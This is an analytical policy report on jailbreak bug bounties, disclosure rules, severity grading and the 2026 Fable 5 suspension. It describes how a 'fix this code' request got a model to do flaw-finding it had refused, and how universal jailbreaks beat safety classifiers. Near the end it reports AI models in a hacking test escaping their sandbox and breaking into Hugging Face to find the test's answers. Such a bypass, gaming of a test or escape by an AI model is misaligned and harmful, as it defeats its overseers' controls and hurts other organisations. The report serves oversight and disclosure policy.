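Suppose a jailbreak works on 90% of the questions in a subject and is tried once on each. It has a 35% chance of working on all ten questions in the private program and a 43% chance of working on all eight in the public challenge. In later trials, Anthropic also counted "high-risk" jailbreaks, which had to work on at least six of eight questions. The same jailbreak would pass that test 96% of the time and would almost certainly meet FAR.AI's 75% threshold.

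The choice of questions also matters. In the private program, only four reports succeeded on the hardest question, while more than 30 succeeded on the easiest.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. His objection is reasonable, particularly if an attacker needs help with only one difficult step. A program can avoid this problem by publishing how many questions each jailbreak got the model to answer, as Sharma and colleagues did.

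### The improved system in 2026

Anthropic next offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). The top reward later rose to $35,000. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares bounty results for four designs.

| Design | Attack queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | High-risk jailbreaks per million queries |
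|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 8.8 |
| A cheap classifier that refers suspicious chats to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 8.8 |
| Final design, whose first check reads the model's internal states | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 5.1 |

The final design is clearly more practical than the 2025 prototype, since it flagged only 0.05% of real traffic. It may also be the hardest to break, but that is less certain. If it were as weak as the first design in the table, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, but there would be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. Its advantage over the third design could easily be luck. Anthropic also changed the rewards, the protected model and half the questions between trials, which makes the results harder to compare.

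Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design. The person who found the one high-risk jailbreak reported needing 30 hours. A report should include both numbers, because the first measures the whole group's effort and the second measures one successful attacker's.

Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the design in the table's third row, but Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The zero in that row therefore means only that the participants found no universal jailbreak, and a regulator who took it to mean that none existed would have been wrong.

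Fable 5 is a similar case. Anthropic said that an external bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours before the June 2026 launch, according to HEAL Security. By the 3/n rule, that would suggest an average of more than about 330 hours per break for those participants. Yet AISI's experts had their first jailbreak within hours. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 calls breaking the cyber safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says the company has found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, which does not rule out less serious ones.

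### The current programs

In July 2026, OpenAI made its biology bounty a continuing program, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's earlier *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* required one prompt to get answers to five questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its general safety bounty.

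Anthropic has a similar private program that covers biological and other mass-casualty weapons. It opened a separate channel on HackerOne to cover cyberattacks after it restored access to Fable 5. The table below draws partly on *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

| Program | Who can take part | Top reward | Secrecy | Who grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
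| OpenAI, biology | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Nondisclosure agreement covering prompts, answers, findings and communications | OpenAI, with an unpublished rubric |
| Anthropic, biology and related weapons | Accepted applicants | $35,000 in the trials published in 2026 | No disclosure without Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Anthropic, with an unpublished rubric |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | No agreement to sign; researchers coordinate the timing of publication with Anthropic | Anthropic, with a published draft scale |

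Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programs. Outsiders can also enter contests run by third parties. In October 2026, the security company Gray Swan relaunched its arena for attacking AI agents with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). A third party has less reason than a developer to reject a good report, although Gray Swan has also done red-teaming for Anthropic.

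### Reading a price from an unclaimed reward

In 2002, the computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed using rewards to measure the security of software. If a company offers $50,000 for a flaw and nobody brings one, finding a flaw probably costs more than $50,000. Rainer Böhme, who compared several kinds of vulnerability market in 2006, likewise treated an unclaimed reward as a lower limit on the price of breaking the software's security. This method is attractive to a regulator because the price comes from the people who look for flaws, so nobody has to estimate their skill.

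The argument has three conditions. People who could find the flaw must know about the offer, trust the company to pay, and have no better buyer. Current AI bounties meet them only partly:

- In a private program, only accepted applicants can claim the money. The price therefore reveals nothing about a skilled attacker who never applied or whom the company turned away.
- The developer decides whether a report qualifies, and OpenAI pays for partial successes at its own discretion. A researcher who expects an argument will value the reward at less than its face value.
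- A criminal may pay more, and a researcher may prefer the reputation that comes from publishing. OpenAI itself offers better money for other work. Its bug bounty program now pays up to $172,000 with bonuses for exceptional critical findings, reports Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*.

Even when all three conditions hold, researchers weigh the cost of searching against the payment they expect, which is smaller than the prize. Suppose a researcher values their time at $200 an hour and sees a 10% chance of being first and having the report accepted. A $50,000 prize is then worth $5,000 to them, or 25 hours of work. If they expect the search to take 40 hours, they will not start, and the prize may go unclaimed even though finding a break would cost only $8,000.

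Rewards can also understate effort, because many people take part for interest or reputation. Anthropic paid about $20 per estimated hour in its private program and about $15 in the public challenge. At $200 an hour, the private program's 4,720 hours would have cost $944,000, about ten times what Anthropic paid. The recorded hours are therefore better evidence of effort than the size of the reward.

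Outsiders also need to know whether anyone has claimed the reward. When OpenAI announced the increase from $25,000 to $50,000, it did not say whether anyone had won the smaller prize, and its nondisclosure terms would prevent a winner from saying so.

Schechter's design avoids some of these problems by raising the reward steadily until somebody claims it, then resetting it to a low level. A regulator could ask for the same, for example with a reward that starts at $10,000 and grows by $5,000 a month. Anyone who has found a jailbreak would be tempted to wait for more money, but would risk a competitor claiming the reward first. The regulator would learn more from the reward at which somebody finally reports a jailbreak than from a fixed prize that nobody claims.

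### Estimating how many flaws remain

If two groups search independently, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how much both have missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way, by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many of the marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose group A finds 20 flaws and group B finds 15, and 6 of them are the same. Group B found 6 of A's 20, or 30%. If B was equally likely to find any flaw, its 15 findings are also about 30% of the total, so the total is

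20 × 15 / 6 = 50.

Together the groups found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different flaws, which leaves about 21 unfound. The estimate is rough. A standard correction for small samples lowers the estimated total from about 50 to 47, with a 95% range that extends to about 67.

Jailbreaks are hard to count this way because it isn't clear when two of them are the same, and the estimate depends on how graders decide. If they merge similar jailbreaks, the lists might shrink to 10 and 8 with 6 in common, for an estimated total of about 13. If they count every difference in wording, the original lists of 20 and 15 might have only one match, for an estimated total of 300.

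Some jailbreaks are also much easier to find than others, which makes the estimate too low. If there are 10 easy jailbreaks that both groups always find and 1,000 hard ones that each group has a 1% chance of finding, each group will find about 20. About 10 of those will match, so the formula gives 40 when the true number is 1,010. The estimate will also be too low if both groups start from the same public techniques. If they divide the work, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high.

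The method also assumes that the number of flaws stays fixed, but developers keep changing their safeguards. A bounty that pays only the first finder discourages the duplicate reports the calculation depends on. A small payment for duplicates would help. The method is probably best kept for faults that people can count, such as the error that let 128 extra tokens through.

### Secrecy and legal risk

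Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticize both companies' biology programs. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks as an independent researcher, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so both have an interest in better terms. But the rules they quote support their criticism. Anthropic forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its consent. Software companies traditionally asked researchers to stay silent for a few months while they fixed a flaw. The AI agreements have no end date, and they don't clearly allow a researcher to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

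Developers have a good case for secrecy in biology. A software exploit loses much of its value once users install the fix, but instructions for making a pathogen remain dangerous after the developer has blocked the prompt that produced them. A published prompt may also work on other companies' models, or on open-weight models that nobody can update. The test questions could also show an attacker which steps experts consider important. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that people shouldn't post powerful jailbreaks publicly.

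That case for secrecy covers prompts, answers and perhaps questions, but not the number of people who tried, the hours they spent or the fact that somebody succeeded, at least after the developer has had time for a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a division that seems reasonable, with agreements that protect the dangerous details but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. The agreements would also let researchers inform governments and other affected developers.

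Letting a developer judge reported jailbreaks of its own model is harder to defend. Accepting a universal jailbreak means admitting that its safeguards failed, so the developer has a reason to set a high bar. Kovacs reports that when one researcher announced a jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic examined the examples and decided that some had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general public information. Anthropic may well have been right, but outsiders had to take its word. An independent expert could review disputed reports without making them public.

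Short programs exclude people who hear about them late or have other work. OpenAI accepted applications for its GPT-5 biology bounty for only three weeks in 2025. Its continuing program largely avoids this problem, though applicants still have to be accepted.

People outside these programs also face legal risk. Asking a model for weapons instructions breaks the developer's usage policy even if the person intends to report the answer. Many software companies offer a safe harbor, a promise not to take action against researchers who act in good faith and follow the rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that this protection may not clearly apply to jailbreaks, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their security programs. One company's promise doesn't bind other companies or prosecutors. In 2022, the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research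 under the main federal hacking law, but that policy concerns security flaws and may not cover attempts to get harmful text.

Researchers who accept the risk may still get no answer. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent the company now called SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak and redacted evidence that its model had explained how to build a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

### What a program should publish

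A regulator that wants to use a bounty as evidence could require the developer to publish the following:

1. The version of the model and safeguards, the dates of the program, and every change to the safeguards while it ran.
2. The rules for admission, and how many people applied, joined and actually attacked the system.
3. The total hours and queries, the method of estimating them, and the time each successful participant needed.
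4. The reward for each kind of result, the dates on which it was available, and whether anyone claimed it.
5. The number of questions, the detail required in an answer, and the rule for calling a jailbreak universal.
6. The number of reports accepted, rejected and set aside as duplicates, with the reasons for rejection.
7. Any successful attack by outsiders that the developer learned of during the same period, such as the expert jailbreaks in Cunningham and colleagues' footnote.
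8. The full secrecy terms and any safe harbor.

A developer can use bug bounty results as evidence without publishing working prompts or dangerous answers. The regulator should be able to inspect both under its own security rules and have independent experts regrade a sample of the reports, including some that the developer rejected. Otherwise, the developer could make a weak system look strong by rejecting reports of successful attacks.

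## Grading and disclosing a reported jailbreak

When somebody reports a jailbreak, others have to decide how dangerous it is, who should fix it and when to make it public. A developer that plays down a serious report leaves attackers with a method that works, while a government that overreacts to a minor one deprives millions of people of a useful product. Software companies have had rules for such reports for decades, but AI companies and governments were still improvising in June 2026, when Anthropic's two most capable models went offline because of one report.

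### How software companies handle a reported flaw

In November 1988, a self-copying program called the Morris worm disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. The US Defense Department responded by funding a coordination center, CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University. Since then, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe, CERT/CC has accepted reports of flaws, coordinated fixes with the affected companies and published advisories once the fixes were out. Because CERT/CC also holds these reports, a company cannot suppress them.

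Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a piece of shared software that twelve companies build into their products. If one company announced a fix alone, attackers could study it and attack the customers of the other eleven. The companies therefore agree to an embargo, which usually runs like this:

1. The researcher privately sends CERT/CC a description of the flaw and a program that triggers it.
2. CERT/CC confirms the flaw, works out which products contain it and gives it a CVE identifier. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public list that began in 1999.
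3. CERT/CC tells all twelve companies, and they agree on a publication date.
4. The software's maintainers write a fix, and each company tests it in its own product.
5. On the agreed date, everyone publishes under the same identifier. If the news leaks or attackers start using the flaw, they publish early.

Deadlines keep companies from delaying indefinitely. CERT/CC normally publishes after 45 days, with or without a fix. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, sets the best-known deadline, which is 90 days. If the company fixes the flaw in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing details, so that users can install the fix. If attackers are already using the flaw, the company gets only seven days. In 2025, Project Zero began announcing flaws within a week of reporting them, naming the product but giving no technical details.

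Two international standards describe the company's role. ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers investigating and fixing flaws. Katie Moussouris, who co-authored both, founded the security company Luta Security and later became the best-known critic of the Fable 5 suspension.

Companies rank flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each one from 0 to 10. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0*, CVSS's base metrics describe qualities of the flaw that stay constant. Other metrics cover factors that change over time, such as whether attackers have working code, or that differ between users.

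Log4Shell, a flaw discovered in 2021 in a logging tool that many Java programs use, has the identifier CVE-2021-44228. NIST gave it the maximum score of 10, as Beraud (2024) notes. In the version of CVSS then in use, the base score for a flaw whose effects spread beyond the faulty program was

1.08 × (exploitability + impact), up to a maximum of 10.

Log4Shell had an exploitability of 3.89, because anyone could attack over a network without an account, and an impact of 6.05, because a successful attacker could take full control. The formula gives 10.7, which the cap reduces to 10. If attackers had needed access to the machine itself, exploitability would have been 2.52 and the score 9.3.

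This system gave thousands of companies common names and dates for flaws and a rough common ranking, but it has never worked perfectly. Attackers were using Log4Shell before its public announcement, and the first fix was incomplete, so administrators had to update several times that December. A high CVSS score also doesn't mean anyone will exploit the flaw. Security teams therefore combine it with EPSS, which estimates the probability of an attack within 30 days, and SSVC, a decision tree for choosing how urgently to act. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws lessons for jailbreaks from all three.

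### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on June 9, 2026. Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that Fable 5's safeguards could be bypassed, according to Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. A person familiar with the discussions told Politico that officials had asked Amazon for feedback. At least five other companies had called officials by the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

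The two sides disagree about what happened next. A senior White House official told Politico that officials had begged Anthropic for hours to work with them. A person close to Anthropic said officials had given the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without detailing the threat. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued on the calls that the bypass was too specific to be as dangerous as a broad jailbreak.

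Late in the afternoon of June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a license to export either model or to give access to any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Lutnick used a power from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that the department had never used, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Export control experts doubted that the power applied, because customers use these models remotely and the export rules do not control remote access.

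On June 26, the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an additional classifier. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) notes that the two sides negotiated the resolution out of public view.

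Members of Congress had asked for the technical evaluation and criteria behind the controls while the controls were still in force (Office of Congressman Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026). He also called the controls a step toward objective standards for the whole government (Swift, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, 2026).

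### What Amazon's researchers had done

The most detailed public description of Amazon's report comes from Moussouris, who received a copy from Anthropic. She said in an *Atlantic* article, quoted by Willison (2026), that Anthropic was not paying her.

According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers collected open-source code with known flaws and wrote new code with flaws planted in it. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the fixes.

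Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could use the same process, because the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. A script that tests a fix may also have to trigger the flaw, which makes it similar to an exploit. Moussouris replies that defenders find, fix and test flaws this way every day. In her view, the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defense.

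Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the flaws as minor, previously known and discoverable by other public models. On June 30, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. It reported that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

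About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. Their signatures support the general point that other models can find flaws and write exploits, but they are weak evidence about the Amazon report, because Moussouris wrote at the time that her colleagues had not read it.

### The case for caution

In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. A White House official told Politico that officials had consulted the National Security Agency on Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, argued that bypassing the safeguards around a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

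The government may have had another motive. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised this when discussing the jailbreak with the company. If this suspicion was a reason for the controls, a new classifier on Fable 5 would not have addressed it.

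Even if Amazon's examples were harmless, officials had some reason to worry. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so only safeguards kept the public from using what Anthropic called the best hacking ability of any model. If a three-word request bypassed those safeguards for easy flaws, it might also have bypassed them for hard ones. AISI's experts had needed only hours to develop their own jailbreak.

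That argument justifies a short restriction on security work, but not a ban on every use of the model by every foreigner. Anthropic can route requests from Fable 5 to its weaker model, Opus 4.8, and could have done so for all code review while both sides tested how far the bypass reached.

A regulator reading about the case should keep track of whose word each statement rests on.

| Statement | Whose word it rests on |
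|---|---|
| Fable 5 fixed code that it had refused to review | Moussouris, who read the report |
| Weaker models could find the same flaws | Anthropic's own tests; Moussouris agrees |
| The bypass opened the full hacking ability of Mythos | Administration officials, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*; Anthropic disagrees |
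| Anthropic refused to fix the problem | Sacks; a source close to Anthropic denies it |
| The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic |
| CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and finds them "extraordinarily strong" | Anthropic |

The last statement matters most, because CAISI is part of the department that imposed the controls. If its researchers thought even the old safeguards were that strong, the technical case for the suspension was weak. A regulator should want CAISI's own account, including how many hours its testers spent and which attacks they tried.

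### What the fix cost

Anthropic doesn't say how many more harmless requests the new classifier blocks. Even a small increase could mean blocking far more harmless requests than attacks. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that Fable 5 receives ten million coding requests a day, 100 of them from attackers using the reported technique, and that the new classifier wrongly blocks an extra 1% of the harmless ones. It would block about 99 attacks and 100,000 harmless requests.

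A blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, so the user gets a weaker answer rather than no answer. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that the organizations most in need of help are left more exposed, because most of them will never qualify for Mythos.

Anthropic's tests showed that Opus 4.8 can find the same flaws that Fable 5 found in the Amazon report. An attacker looking for those flaws would therefore lose little by being rerouted to Opus 4.8. The classifier reduces risk only if it also stops Fable 5 from finding flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss.

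### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

During the dispute, the two sides had no common measure of how serious a jailbreak was. After the controls ended, Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which has four axes. Anthropic is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, the program that gives selected organizations access to Mythos for defensive work.

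| Axis | What graders judge | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Expert-level output, or a large speedup for experts |
| Breadth | How many offensive tasks or targets it works on | One technique that works on many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | The model does most of the work |
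| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It is public, or so obvious that it might as well be |

Graders add the four scores and convert the total into a level: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, grading stops and the finding is CJS-0.

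Graders may raise the calculated level but never lower it. They might raise it if the model reveals a new critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix is possible soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with others. This rule keeps a developer from arguing the level down afterward, but it doesn't prevent low scores on the axes in the first place.

Adding the scores makes sense if each point multiplies the risk by about the same factor, because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the original quantities. If every point stood for a threefold increase, for example, four extra points would mean 3⁴ = 81 times the risk, whichever axes they came from. But the draft gives no evidence that a point for discoverability increases risk as much as a point for capability gain.

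Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell. If a jailbreak had let a model discover that flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high. A jailbreak that led a model to the same discovery today would add no capability and be graded CJS-0, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

By contrast, Log4Shell's CVSS base score is still 10. That score measures how bad the flaw is for someone who hasn't fixed it, while the CJS level measures how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do.

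### Scoring the Amazon report

The table below applies the draft scale to Amazon's findings. Two careful graders could honestly arrive at either column.

| Axis | Lower reading | Higher reading |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, since weaker models found the same flaws | Above zero, if the technique also reveals flaws that weaker models miss |
| Breadth | Low, since it covers one kind of task | High, since it may work on almost any code |
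| Ease of weaponization | Low, since making the test scripts took several manual steps | High, since the request is three ordinary words and finding the flaw may be all an expert needs |
| Discoverability | Full score, since programmers type this request every day | Full score |

On the lower reading, the capability gain is zero, so the result is CJS-0 whatever the other three axes score. On the higher reading, all four axes count. If the other three add up to eight points, a gain of one brings the total to nine. The smallest possible disagreement about capability gain can therefore change the result more than any disagreement about the other axes.

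Whether the gain is graded as zero depends partly on whether the grader is judging the examples or the technique. Amazon's researchers used known flaws and flaws they had planted themselves. If those flaws were easy, weaker models would find them too, and the comparison would not show what "fix this code" does with harder targets. The informative test would apply the request to code whose flaws only Mythos 5 can find. If Fable 5 fixed them, the officials' fear would be justified. Anthropic reports that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it hasn't described such a test.

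Graders must also decide what it means to say that a weaker model "could" find a flaw. If Fable 5 finds nine flaws out of ten on the first try, and a weaker model finds the same nine only after fifty tries and with many false alarms, Fable 5 still saves an attacker a lot of work. Graders therefore need to know how many tries each model took, what hints it received and how often it raised false alarms. Under the draft scale, false alarms that only an expert can sort out lower the gain, so graders should count them for both models.

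The safeguards apparently failed in the single exploit demonstration, because exploit development is on Anthropic's list of activities that Fable 5 should block. This is true even if Haiku 4.5 could have written the same code. A jailbreak graded CJS-0 can still disprove a certified claim that a system does not write exploits, so a regulator should record both the grade and whether the jailbreak disproves the claim.

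I think CJS-0 is the most likely result for the examples that Moussouris and Anthropic describe, but nobody has published enough evidence to grade the technique.

### Weak points of the scale

For now, the companies writing the scale would also grade themselves by it. Since a finding of zero capability gain ends the assessment, a developer has an incentive to choose a comparison that makes the gain look small. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the scale but would let researchers appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and published statistics would show how often this happened.

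An independent grader would also have helped in June. Anthropic may have made the dispute worse by engaging Moussouris, because the administration saw her as a political opponent, according to remarks an unnamed source made to Axios, which Kahn repeats. Both sides would need to accept a grader before a dispute begins.

The moving comparison also has a flaw, because it can miss an increase in total danger. Suppose attackers can get the same exploit out of five companies' models. Each company can cite the other four and report a gain of zero, although the five models together have made attacks much easier. Zero may still be the right score for a government deciding whether to suspend one model, since attackers would use another. To track the total danger, graders could publish a second score that compares the jailbreak with the tools available on a fixed date, such as the start of the previous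 year.

The scale also covers only cyberattacks, and adapting it to biology would require new scoring rules as well as new examples. A jailbreak that reveals one crucial step in making a pathogen could be narrow, hard to use and known to a single researcher. If it scored 4 points for capability gain and none on the other axes, it would have the same total as a jailbreak that scored 1 point on each axis. Graders could raise the level at their discretion, but the worst biological cases shouldn't depend on that. A better rule would set a high minimum level for any jailbreak that gives experts substantial help with a mass-casualty weapon.

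The draft doesn't link its severity levels to government action. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. A government would still have to decide which level justifies a restriction and how broad that restriction may be.

### Why a jailbreak is not like a software bug

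A jailbreak can't be fixed by changing a faulty line of code, as many software bugs can. Developers usually train the model or a classifier on examples of the attack, which may block one wording but miss a paraphrase. Google cites the difficulty of fixing jailbreaks as a reason not to run a disclosure program for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples.

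People also have to agree that there is something to fix. Nobody disputes this when a web server gives its passwords to strangers. But Moussouris argues that a model responding to "fix this code" is working as intended, and for many of the people who type it, she is right.

One jailbreak may work on models from several companies, even though the models share no code. CERT/CC can look up which products contain a faulty software library, but finding out which models a jailbreak affects means testing every model, and testing again when a company releases a new one. A CVE-style identifier would therefore have to name the technique, and graders would need a rule for when two wordings count as the same technique.

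Embargoes also become harder to manage. Each additional developer who hears about a jailbreak adds some risk of a leak, but developers of open-weight models can protect only future releases. The embargo may never end for a prompt that produces instructions for a biological weapon.

Developers may also prefer not to acknowledge a report. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could help people who later sue the developer for negligence, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave note. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring developers to acknowledge reports, so that failing to do so also carries a legal risk.

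### Three places to send a report

Researchers and officials have begun to build or propose central channels, but the one with the most government support is not designed for jailbreaks.

| | FLARE-AI | Clearinghouse proposed by Barton-Cooper and Gleave | Gold Eagle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Researchers at six US universities built the tool; CERT/CC coordinates the reports | An independent organization | The US Treasury, with support from other agencies |
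| What it handles | Flaws in AI systems | Jailbreaks and other flaws in models | Flaws in ordinary software |
| What happens to a report | It enters CERT/CC's existing process | Graders score it, then tell all affected developers and relevant government bodies at once | Agencies and companies confirm the flaw and prioritize a fix |
| Main limit | Developers have to choose to take part | Nobody has set it up | The order behind it doesn't mention jailbreaks |

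FLARE-AI, an open-source tool released in July 2026, requires the least new infrastructure. It can use CERT/CC's experience with embargoes and reputation for independence. But to judge a jailbreak as reliably as they judge a software flaw, CERT/CC's staff would need access to many models and to experts in fields such as biology.

The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would have those experts. It would check the identity of people who submit reports, grade each report by a common standard, and set an embargo long enough for a reasonable fix. Afterward, it would help researchers publish their work and pay them from a fund that developers finance. It would also publish how often people break each model, how severely, and how long the fixes take.

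A clearinghouse funded by developers could come to depend on them, so a regulator should set fees that stay the same whatever the graders find. The clearinghouse's collection of working jailbreaks would also make it a target for thieves. It should keep the prompts separate from the harmful answers and delete any answers it no longer needs.

Gold Eagle comes from the White House order of June 2, which called for a clearinghouse to coordinate scanning for software vulnerabilities and distributing patches. It began work in July and is housed in the Treasury, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. SC Media reports that it coordinates fixes but does not order companies to make them.

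If a jailbroken model discovers a new flaw in a hospital's software, Gold Eagle could help get that software fixed, but it has no stated role in fixing the model's safeguards. Amazon's researchers used known flaws and ones they had planted, so Gold Eagle could have done little with their report. The government could extend Gold Eagle's mandate to jailbreaks, but researchers abroad may hesitate to send a US agency a method for jailbreaking a model, and some companies might fear that a report would bring another sudden ban.

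### A timetable for jailbreak reports

The 90-day software deadline leaves time to write a fix, test it and distribute it. Developers of hosted models can distribute a fix almost instantly, so a regulator could reasonably set shorter limits. The following are starting points for a report about a hosted model:

1. **Within one day**, the developer acknowledges the report. If the researcher believes that it concerns a mass-casualty weapon or an attack in progress, the clearinghouse and the regulator receive it at the same time.
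2. **Within three days**, an independent grader reproduces the jailbreak, compares the results with those of other available tools and assigns a provisional level. The grader tests the technique on harder targets as well as on the examples in the report.
3. **While the grading continues**, the regulator may restrict the affected kind of request if the possible harm is severe. It suspends the whole model only if no narrower measure would work, and it gives the developer its technical reasons in writing.
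4. **Within 14 days**, the developer deploys a fix. Testers try paraphrases and related attacks, and measure how many additional harmless requests the fix blocks.
5. **Within 30 days**, the clearinghouse publishes the affected models, the severity level, the date of the fix and its cost to ordinary users. It withholds working prompts for as long as they would be dangerous on any model.

Jassy called the White House on Thursday, June 11. Under this timetable, a grader would have had until Sunday, June 14, to try "fix this code" on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Until then, the regulator could have had Anthropic send Fable 5's code review requests to Opus 4.8 while the rest of the service kept running.

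## Reporting incidents after release

An incident report describes harm that has occurred or nearly occurred, while a jailbreak report describes what somebody could do with a model. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including health care providers and emergency services. The criminal demanded ransoms, some of more than $500,000. A red team might have found that the agent would help with such thefts, but not how many a criminal would commit or what they would cost the victims.

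Incidents also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed an evaluation of how well its models could hack. It had switched off their safeguards and cut them off from the internet, except for one service that fetches software. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found an unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. They had reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test. OpenAI had not planned for an attack on another company as a way of cheating.

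### Harm that leaves no report

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. If Hugging Face had missed it too, there might have been no report. Other misuse is even harder to notice. Somebody who gets weapons instructions from a chatbot and saves them for later leaves no trace except a chat log.

Incident reports also don't cover flaws that nobody has used yet. A universal jailbreak can exist for a year without causing an incident, so a clean record may only mean that no capable attacker has tried.

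Near misses are events that could have caused harm but didn't. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts them as incidents, but most legal reporting duties don't cover them. If one in fifty dangerous events causes harm, a regulator that collects reports only of harmful events sees only one of every fifty cases it could have studied.

### The duties in California, New York and the EU

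California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Under the legal text, which is available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "critical safety incident" is any of four events:

1. Somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
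3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
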